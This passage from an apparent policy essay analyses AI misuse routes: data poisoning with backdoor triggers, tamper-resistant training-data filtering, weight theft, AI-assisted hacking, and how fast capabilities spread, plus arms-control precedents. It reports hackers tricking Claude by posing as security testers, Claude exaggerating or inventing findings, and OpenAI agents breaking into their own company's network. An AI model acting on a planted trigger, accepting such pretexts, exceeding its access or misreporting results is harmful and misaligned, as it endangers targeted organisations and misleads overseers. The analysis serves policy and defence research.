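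Claude had many attempts and could practise against the monitor, which an outsider usually couldn't do. The finding by Clarke and colleagues is more troubling for developers. One of their models never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned examples, but with 100,000 clean examples added, it did so 72% of the time when the trigger was present. A company that tested the poisoned batch separately would have concluded the batch was safe.

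Defenders still have some advantages. The attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect the data, test the finished model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Poisoning is also a roundabout method for a criminal, who can download a model and remove its refusals directly. It would be more useful to an insider or to a state that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI. Developers can probably make poisoning through the open web unreliable, but an insider who can add to the fine-tuning data will be much harder to stop.

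### Altered open-weight models

The developer of a hosted model can put safeguards around it and monitor its customers, but neither measure works on someone who downloads a model. Any safeguard in an open-weight model therefore has to be built into the weights and survive further training by someone who wants to remove it.

Refusals don't meet this standard, because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that even defences designed to resist tampering have usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each step being one small update to the weights. The researchers instead tried to stop the model from acquiring the knowledge.

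The team began with a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version ran some of these documents through a small AI model and kept the ones it classified as harmless enough. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining text and found no loss of general knowledge.

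When the researchers attacked their own models, the filtered ones resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. That was more than ten times what the earlier defences could withstand. The filtered models also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles how a trained model processes dangerous material.

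Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could run it longer at little extra cost. They think suitable training text would be harder to get. The dataset they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and the dataset covers only fairly harmless knowledge. That expense might stop a lone individual, but a state or a rich terrorist group could afford it.

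An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge directly. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models used it well. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence withstood supplied passages combined with fine-tuning. The researchers point out that somebody who can find the right passage could read it themselves. This is a good answer if the attacker needs one fact, but less convincing if they need a patient expert to combine hundreds of facts and explain why an experiment failed.

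Filtering can remove precise scientific facts that appear in relatively few documents, but it doesn't reliably remove general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. Hacking knowledge would be especially difficult to filter out, because programmers need much of it to find and repair flaws. The results also come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so a more capable model might work out some of what its developers left out.

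The team had hoped to do better by teaching models false biology, but this gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. A more recent idea, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, is to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model during training so that the developer can delete it. That might let a company keep the full model for trusted customers and publish a safer version.

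Developers have to choose these measures before they release a model. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies said they filtered harmful material from their training data, but none explained precisely what it had removed or how well the filter had worked. Nobody can fix the models already in circulation, so this path will stay open for any ability they already have. Developers can still close it for future abilities, either by keeping the weights private or, in fields like biology, by making the knowledge they filter out hard to restore.

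### Stolen weights

Keeping weights private helps only if nobody steals them. A thief could alter a stolen model as freely as an openly released one, and its developer might not know about the theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND proposed five levels of security, each meant to stop most attempts by a particular kind of attacker.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Assumed resources |
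|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

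Nevo and his co-authors identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights, including bribery, break-ins and software flaws. They recommended keeping fewer copies, letting fewer people use them and preparing for dishonest employees. They thought level five was not yet possible and would take years of work and help from governments.

One promising defence against the theft of model weights is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that store them. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte-sized model would take more than 11 days, giving security staff time to notice. A thief inside the building might still be able to carry off a hard drive.

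When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stronger security, including limits on outgoing data. It designed these protections mainly to guard against criminals and other attackers without a state's resources, which would put the protections closer to RAND's level three than to level five.

Events in 2026 suggest that leading companies are still far from ready for an attack by a determined state. When OpenAI's agents broke into its own network in July, the company was slow to notice. The agents had an advantage over an outside thief because they were already running on OpenAI's computers. But they also made little effort to hide from the security team, whereas a foreign intelligence service would try to avoid detection. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues during its training delay. Many were probably minor, and finding them is a good sign, but a company that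 was ready for a determined state would not have had so many left to find.

Trusted outsiders can leak weights too. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

Companies can probably stop ordinary criminals from stealing their models, because they have far more than $1 million to spend on security. Against the most capable states, they can only make theft slower and more expensive. Delaying theft can still be worthwhile, since a stolen model loses much of its value once open-weight models catch up with it.

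### Crime and espionage

Most known misuse of AI is by people who want money or information. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The hackers tricked Claude by pretending to be security testers. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes exaggerated or made up its findings. Anthropic noticed the campaign and banned the accounts.

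Many attackers now use tools that no single company can switch off. ARTEX, released in July 2026, is free software that uses AI to test an organisation's defences. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that hackers were misusing it by August. It disappeared from GitHub, a website for sharing software, on 8 October. *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. The count includes panels that belong to researchers and security testers as well as attackers. But removing the original didn't stop people from using copies.

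On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) explains that attackers combine tools like ARTEX with cheap open-weight models, or with commercial models that they access through illegal resellers. The tools work quickly, search thoroughly and run without breaks. However, they exploit familiar weaknesses, such as an access key that somebody forgot to delete, and they produce so much activity that defenders can easily detect them. The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

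Only three weeks earlier, British officials had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in attacks, but acknowledged that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are consistent if attackers have mostly been using AI to find old mistakes faster, which would also mean that the more serious attacks are still to come.

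The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, warns that largely automated attacks have targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including police forces and government agencies, since at least October. "Super intelligence" here means AI. American agencies use the term because of an order from the Trump administration, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The FBI gave no number of attacks and named no victims, so its notice is evidence that the problem is widespread but doesn't show how much damage it has done. People still choose the targets and supervise the tools. Some failures may also have other causes. Several large American computer systems went down in November, and Stanton found no evidence connecting the outages to ARTEX.

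AI probably helps low-skilled attackers most. The law firm Mishcon warns that people whom organisations used to dismiss as low-risk may now be considerably more dangerous (*Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*). It adds that 31% of breaches now begin with a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. AI may have contributed to that increase, but the figures alone can't separate its effect from other causes.

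Good security may stop being enough. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. The test had no deliberately planted flaw. Criminals may not have models this good, but defenders can't assume criminals will be limited to ARTEX and forgotten keys for long.

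### People who want mass destruction

The rise in cybercrime shows how quickly people adopt a useful tool, but it is weak evidence of how many of them want a catastrophe. A blackmailer needs victims who can pay, and a spy usually wants to go unnoticed. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. The risk of mass destruction therefore depends mainly on how much AI would help the few people who already want it.

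The best-studied example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. It had thousands of members, trained scientists, its own laboratories and plenty of money. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed some of its senior members in prison for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). The cult spent years trying to make biological weapons but apparently never hurt anyone with them. When it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain. Its chemists did better, but an expensive plant for making sarin in bulk never worked properly, and the sarin used in the subway was impure and badly dispersed.

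Aum is good evidence that motive and money are not enough. Its leaders trusted loyal followers over outside experts, abandoned projects that went badly, and hurried the final attack because they expected a police raid. AI wouldn't necessarily have made them more sensible, and it couldn't have done the laboratory work for them.

But some of Aum's failures were mistakes that a competent adviser might have caught, and AI can advise a group that would not dare consult an expert. Danzig and his co-authors compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, since many attempts fail but one may not. To use invented numbers, since nobody has reliable ones, suppose that 100 groups or individuals seriously attempt mass murder over several decades and 1% of them have the necessary skill. If AI raised that share to 10%, the expected number of capable attackers would rise from one to ten, even if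 no more people wanted to kill. The rarity of past attacks is therefore only partly reassuring.

Developers of hosted models have a better chance of stopping a group like Aum than of stopping an ordinary thief, because a weapons programme takes a long time. If each suspicious request has an independent 5% chance of prompting a human review, 50 requests have a 92% chance of prompting at least one. A careful group could reduce that chance by spreading its requests among several companies or disguising them as ordinary research. With a downloaded model, it could avoid the reviews entirely.

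### The cheapest path

An attacker needs only one of these paths and will usually take the cheapest one that works. Suppose a criminal could get the same help by stealing a model for $1 million, deceiving a hosted model for $50,000, or altering a downloaded one for $1,000. The criminal would still choose the downloaded model if theft became ten times as expensive or hosted models got better at refusing. Those defenses would matter a great deal if the criminal needed an ability that no open-weight model had.

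Security at the leading companies matters most for the newest and most dangerous abilities, and each open release reduces what it can protect. This is a strong argument for testing a model thoroughly, including after hostile fine-tuning, before publishing its weights, but a much weaker one for restricting open-weight models that add little to those already available.

Experiments could resolve some of the remaining uncertainty. A developer could let an outside team secretly poison a large research model, then put the model through its normal screening and safety training. If the developer's staff usually found the backdoor or removed it by accident, poisoning would look like a manageable problem. To test tamper resistance, researchers could pay skilled teams $1,000, $100,000 and $10 million to restore filtered knowledge to a model near the frontier. Unlike a count of training steps, the results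 would show which kinds of attacker the filter could stop. Companies could test their security by hiring a team with the resources of an attacker at RAND's level four to try to steal a set of decoy weights.

It is much harder to find out how many people would use AI for mass murder. Companies could pool anonymous records of customers who sought such help, including how far they got and whether they seemed serious. A steady number of attempts would be mildly reassuring if detection stayed equally good, while a rising number of competent attempts would justify tighter limits on open model releases. But the records would cover only hosted models, and a cautious attacker has good reason to use a downloaded one.

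## How fast do dangerous capabilities spread?

An attacker can misuse a downloaded model only for things the model can do. So a lot depends on how long a dangerous ability stays with the few companies that can afford to develop it before others can train, copy or download a model that has it.

### Why the biggest spenders go first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat AI development as two conversions. Hardware turns a developer's investment, *i*, into a quantity of computing, and training methods turn the computing into performance, *p*:

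*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Over time, chips get cheaper and methods get better. This makes any given level of performance cheaper to reach (the access effect) and increases the performance that a fixed budget buys (the performance effect). For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose one company spends $1 billion on training, another spends $10 million and a hobbyist spends $10,000. Every improvement helps all three, so the richest company reaches a new ability first, then the smaller company, then the hobbyist. By the time the hobbyist has it, the richest company has something better. If the ability is dangerous, the richest company can use the time before the others catch up to warn people or build defences.

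Pilz and colleagues note some exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A specialised tool that helped someone design a pathogen might therefore appear first in a university laboratory. A leading developer may also not notice what its model can do until after releasing it. Once a model is good enough to cause a particular harm, a better one matters only if it helps the defenders.

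### How quickly the cost falls

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a capability threefold each year, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, which is about 1.41-fold a year. The cost of the capability then falls by a factor of 3 × 1.41, or about 4.2, each year. If it costs $100 million today, it will cost $1 million, the budget RAND assumes for a crime syndicate, after

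log(100) / log(4.2) ≈ 3.2 years

Hardware matters less than methods here. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a slower rate for hardware, 30% a year, which would add only about two months.

A legal cap counts operations instead of dollars, so better methods affect it directly but cheaper chips don't. MIRI's draft treaty sets its main limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and leaves anything below 10²² FLOP unregulated. If better methods reduce the operations needed at the same threefold rate each year, a capability that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP will fall below 10²² after about 4.2 years (log(100) / log(3)).

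The threefold rate comes from a study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Its lead author, Anson Ho, now thinks the rate is probably higher. He gave a new estimate in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 and found rates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. It forecast a rate of about twentyfold for the following year, with an even wider range.

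| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | $100 million to $1 million | 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | Models from 2012 to 2023 | 3.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast | 1.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

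The newer figures are higher partly because they include training after the first stage, and MIRI's also include methods such as distillation that help followers catch up without advancing the frontier. Catching up is the right thing to measure when the question is spread. But the data are poor, because companies seldom disclose how much compute they used and developers tune models to score well on popular tests. Ho mentions that fitting lines to a handful of models has occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

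The rate also depends on the skill. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives rates of mostly 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year for tests of knowledge and language prediction, but more than tenfold for mathematics and coding. Hacking is more like coding than a general knowledge test, so hacking ability may spread faster than the older average implies.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives the best reason to expect slower spread. The older study implied that methods became 22,000 times more efficient in 11 years. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and found that these innovations explained a gain of less than tenfold. They estimated the total gain for small models at less than a hundredfold, or at most 1.5-fold a year. Most of the rest of the 22,000-fold gain seems to come from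 the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the earlier design grows with compute.

If so, much of the measured progress came from a one-time change that helped more as budgets grew, and abilities that transformers already have should get cheaper more slowly. However, the team used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP per model and extrapolated to 10²³. They also didn't test improvements in training data, which Ho thinks account for much of the recent progress. MIRI's figures come from years when nearly everyone was already using transformers, and costs seem to have fallen faster in those years than before. The threefold rate now looks more like a cautious assumption than a central estimate, though twofold is still possible.

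Falling compute requirements also force a regulator to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. One H100, which is considerably more powerful than a consumer chip, can do about 3 × 10²² operations in a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, roughly what the largest models of 2025 used, would need only that much after about seven years if requirements fall threefold a year, or after three and a half years if they fall tenfold a year.

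### How far open-weight models trail

Most people who want a capable model won't need to train one, because somebody else will publish the weights. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with.

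Both figures may be too low, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that the gap was almost twice as long on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more measurements from autumn 2026.

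| Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General, January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI |
| General, public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| General, private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
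| Hacking, models from April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Assembling furniture from photographs, September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The careful measurements here all show a lag of ten months or less. AISI found a shorter hacking gap on brief exercises than on simulated attacks with many steps. The simulated attacks are closer to real intrusions, but there were fewer of them.

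All these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leaders reached the followers' present level from how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' present level. Defenders need the second figure, but nobody can measure it in advance. The two can differ a lot after a sudden jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. However, the best closed model already scored 60 on the same index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. AISI warned that its own result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview.

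Forecasts have also become outdated quickly. In May 2026 Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The October measurement suggests it had not caught up in hacking, so Amodei's estimate about hacking was probably reasonable.

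A model half a year behind can still do a lot of damage. Developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to work out how to attack Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of the six versions tested.

### Home computers and scattered chips

Large open-weight models still need several expensive chips to run, but smaller models soon match them. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the real delay may be longer. In a talk reported by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman made what he calls a conservative prediction that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would fit on such a chip by late 2027. GLM-5.2 was four to seven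 months behind the frontier in hacking, so even this forecast implies a delay of about two years from the frontier to a home computer.

These figures are for running a model. Training one on scattered computers is much harder, because the chips have to share updates several times a second (Transformer, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). Newer methods reduce this traffic by letting groups of chips work separately for a while before combining their results. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version Google DeepMind developed for training across distant data centres.

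Volunteers have also trained fairly large models together over the internet. The best example is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights from March 2026, according to 0G, a company with a competing system. But in the basic method each participant has to hold a full copy of the model, as IBTimes UK's *From Centralised Data Centers to Decentralised AI Training* points out. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, more than the combined memory of 30 top gaming chips, and training requires additional memory. Some newer systems split the model between participants, which requires more communication.

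A government or company with several hidden clusters is therefore a more realistic threat to a compute cap than thousands of people with gaming computers. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for traffic between clusters. A competent operator might disguise the traffic, and lower size limits would require monitoring many more harmless computers.

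### Distillation

A developer can skip some of the work that went into a stronger model by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

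The Chinese defence is right that American companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, and that the practice is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, so the complaint is about distilling another company's model without its permission.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because Chinese companies get less credit for their progress if it came mainly from distillation.

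Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, offers some independent evidence. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho guesses that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage. Olmo 3, an open-weight model, outperformed similar models after training on a sixth as much data, though distillation was only part of its developers' method. Smaller models also benefit less from distillation. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, while distilled versions with 32 billion and 1.5 billion weights scored 62.1% and 33.8%.

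Followers can also copy a leader's ideas without distillation, which means training on the leader's outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Distillation therefore seems to be one factor among several, though it may well be the largest.

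Distillation can shorten the lag but not remove it. A follower has to wait until the stronger model is available and then needs perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader keeps working. Leaders could lengthen the wait by offering their best models only to selected customers, but that would cost them revenue and would not affect models whose weights are already public.

### What slows the spread

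Leaders are spending more every year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Few followers can keep up. But this spending advances the frontier without making older abilities more expensive, so it protects a leader's position far better than it prevents others from getting a particular dangerous ability.

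Trade secrets slow the access effect. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. When methods are secret, followers have to rediscover them or hire people who know them. Leading companies have an advantage in hiring, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Rediscovering methods also takes experiments, which use a lot of compute. At MiniMax and Z.ai, experiments still cost much more than the final training runs, which suggests that these companies cannot simply copy existing methods.

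The cost of running a model may delay recursive self-improvement outside the leading companies, but it will seldom stop a criminal. Running thousands of AI researchers around the clock would require a large data centre, while a hacker needs far less computing power. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance was falling fivefold to tenfold a year.

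### How much lag each view needs

The pessimists' argument is the same however long the lag is. If one careless or malicious user is enough for a catastrophe, such a user will eventually be able to afford the dangerous ability as long as its cost keeps falling. The pessimists would be wrong if the cost levelled off while only a few actors could afford the ability, or if good defences arrived first. Gundlach's results don't rule out such a levelling off, but the recent figures make it look unlikely.

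A worldwide halt works only if the lag lasts as long as the halt does. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100 times the compute that the cap allows, and governments want 20 years. Training methods would have to improve by no more than 26% a year, well below even the lowest rate in the table of estimates. So the ban on research would have to work nearly as well as the ban on large training runs. A five-year halt would still work if training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year.

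Dangerous AI cannot be limited to a few actors for long if companies publish comparable weights within ten months. If nobody published or leaked them, a group with $1 million would have to wait for training costs to fall. For a capability that costs $100 million today, that would take about three years at the threefold rate and less than two at the tenfold rate. That delay would be enough for a policy meant to gain time, but not for one meant to last indefinitely. A rival company with $100 million would not have to wait.

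The American lead would have to be two to four times its current length for careful developers to take the extra year or two that Amodei wants without help from the developers behind them.

Defenders can prepare only if they can act before a dangerous capability spreads. A lag of half a year is probably enough for a large software company that can fix its own products and send out updates, but not for software that volunteers maintain, and still less for vaccines. Even if nobody published model weights, training costs would probably fall too quickly to leave time for defences that take five years to build.

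## Will states and militaries accept limits that can be checked?

Competitors catch up with the leading developers within months, so a government that slows only its own developers gains little time. A halt, a compute cap or a shared slowdown would work only if rival states accepted the same limits and could check whether the others were complying. Governments have tried limits like these on other dangerous technologies, with mixed results.

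### Why some limits last

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) reviews more than a century of attempts to limit weapons and finds that success depends on whether a limit is desirable and feasible. A limit is desirable when a weapon seems cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising and isn't very useful. It is feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it, others can check that they do, and only a few countries need to agree.

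When states decide which weapons to give up, usefulness tends to matter more than horror. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, yet most countries have given up gas, while the nuclear powers keep their bombs because the bombs give them unique political power. Arms control therefore succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable. This is discouraging for limits on AI, which many militaries expect to change war completely.

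Clear rules last longer than complicated ones. Before the First World War, European powers banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but the wording technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Accidents can also break an agreement. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

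States obey limits mainly because they expect their rivals to respond to a violation with one of their own. Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter much less. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars by the political scientist James Morrow, who found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

Only the United States and China have companies near the frontier, so an agreement on the largest training runs could start with two countries, as the main Cold War treaties did. But AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and nobody can cleanly separate its military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to curb costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI unworkable and would instead seek limits on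 particular uses.

### The price of openness

Inspections could ease states' fears of secret cheating, but states usually refuse them, for reasons Coe and Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains more by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned than by keeping it.

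They model a state that could arm in secret and a rival that watches it. If both care almost as much about the future as the present, the first state will keep a deal without inspections when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, *τ* is the chance that the rival detects a round that fails, *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer for keeping the deal, and a cheat loses it when the rival finds out.

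Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If each round has a 10% chance of success, the deal holds as long as the rival would detect at least 22% of failed rounds. At 20%, the rival must detect at least 63%. At 30%, even perfect detection isn't enough, because the state might succeed before anyone could respond. Coe and Vaynman assume that each round is short and achieves little, which gives the rival time to react. That assumption is weaker for AI, because a government that already has a large data centre could start a banned training run at once and finish it within months.

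Inspections raise *τ*, but they can also make an attack more attractive to the inspecting state. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count from outside. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

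A compute cap is the AI limit most like a limit on warships. Outsiders can see large data centres, and counting the chips inside reveals little about how to build a better model. A ban on research is much harder to check safely, because an inspector who read a company's training code would see the methods its rivals most want to copy. A compute cap is the easiest limit to check, but it is also one of the quickest to lose its effect as training methods improve.

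### Bombs, germs and edited embryos

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then, and nine do now. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Most other countries joined the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepting inspections of their civilian nuclear sites.

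Kennedy was giving a warning, so the difference between his figure and today's exaggerates what the treaty achieved. American promises to defend allies, and the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium, may have done as much as the treaty. Inspectors also failed to uncover a secret enrichment programme in Iraq, a member of the treaty, until after its defeat in 1991.

Nuclear nonproliferation is the best precedent for limiting a dangerous technology to a few countries. Six more countries, including South Africa, have built nuclear weapons since 1963, or about one a decade. AI has spread faster. Open-weight models, which anyone can copy, have recently trailed the best models by less than a year. Limits on AI would also be harder to check, because inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but no measurement can distinguish a civilian frontier model from a military one.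 The Non-Proliferation Treaty also did not stop the existing nuclear powers from expanding their arsenals, which reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. A similar agreement on AI could keep dangerous systems from most countries while the United States and China went on building them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes further by banning germ weapons for everyone, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it, joined it, and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. In 1989 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

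Lamberth and Scharre count the Biological Weapons Convention among the successful early bans. Most countries seem to have obeyed it, but a member ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. Governments later negotiated a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because it feared exposing its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, and AI companies would probably raise the same objection. But frontier AI training needs far more electricity and specialised equipment than growing germs does, so a large secret project should be easier to find, though a small one might not be.

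In human gene editing, one scientist broke an informal norm. In 2015 an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until the safety questions were settled. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced that twins had been born from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to try something similar, but Russia's health ministry called it premature.

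The norm survived partly because no country felt threatened by He Jiankui's experiment or saw an advantage in matching it. A company or state that broke a limit on AI might gain money or power, which would give its rivals a reason to follow. The harm from his experiment was also confined to a few children, and the authorities could punish him afterwards. Punishment comes too late if a single violation can be catastrophic. The closest AI parallel to his case is altering an open-weight model, which a small group can do without a government's help or knowledge.

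### One state's danger, another's weapon

States may disagree in good faith about which AI systems are dangerous. A model that finds and exploits software flaws is alarming in the hands of a criminal and dangerous to a country under attack, but it is a useful weapon to a military. A drone that picks its own targets may terrify the people below, but its owner values it because it keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link.

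A military has reason to fear a system that won't obey it, so rivals share an interest in reliable AI, especially near nuclear weapons. But a general who expects to lose without a system may use it before it is reliable, much as the teams in the race models cut back on safety.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting features and behavior that outsiders can observe, rather than software. If governments fear swarms of small drones that choose their own targets, they could ban all small armed drones, since those that choose their own targets look much like those that don't. They could also set rules for how unmanned ships behave near other vessels. But the drone ban would require armies to give up weapons they already rely on, and bans are easier before a weapon enters service.

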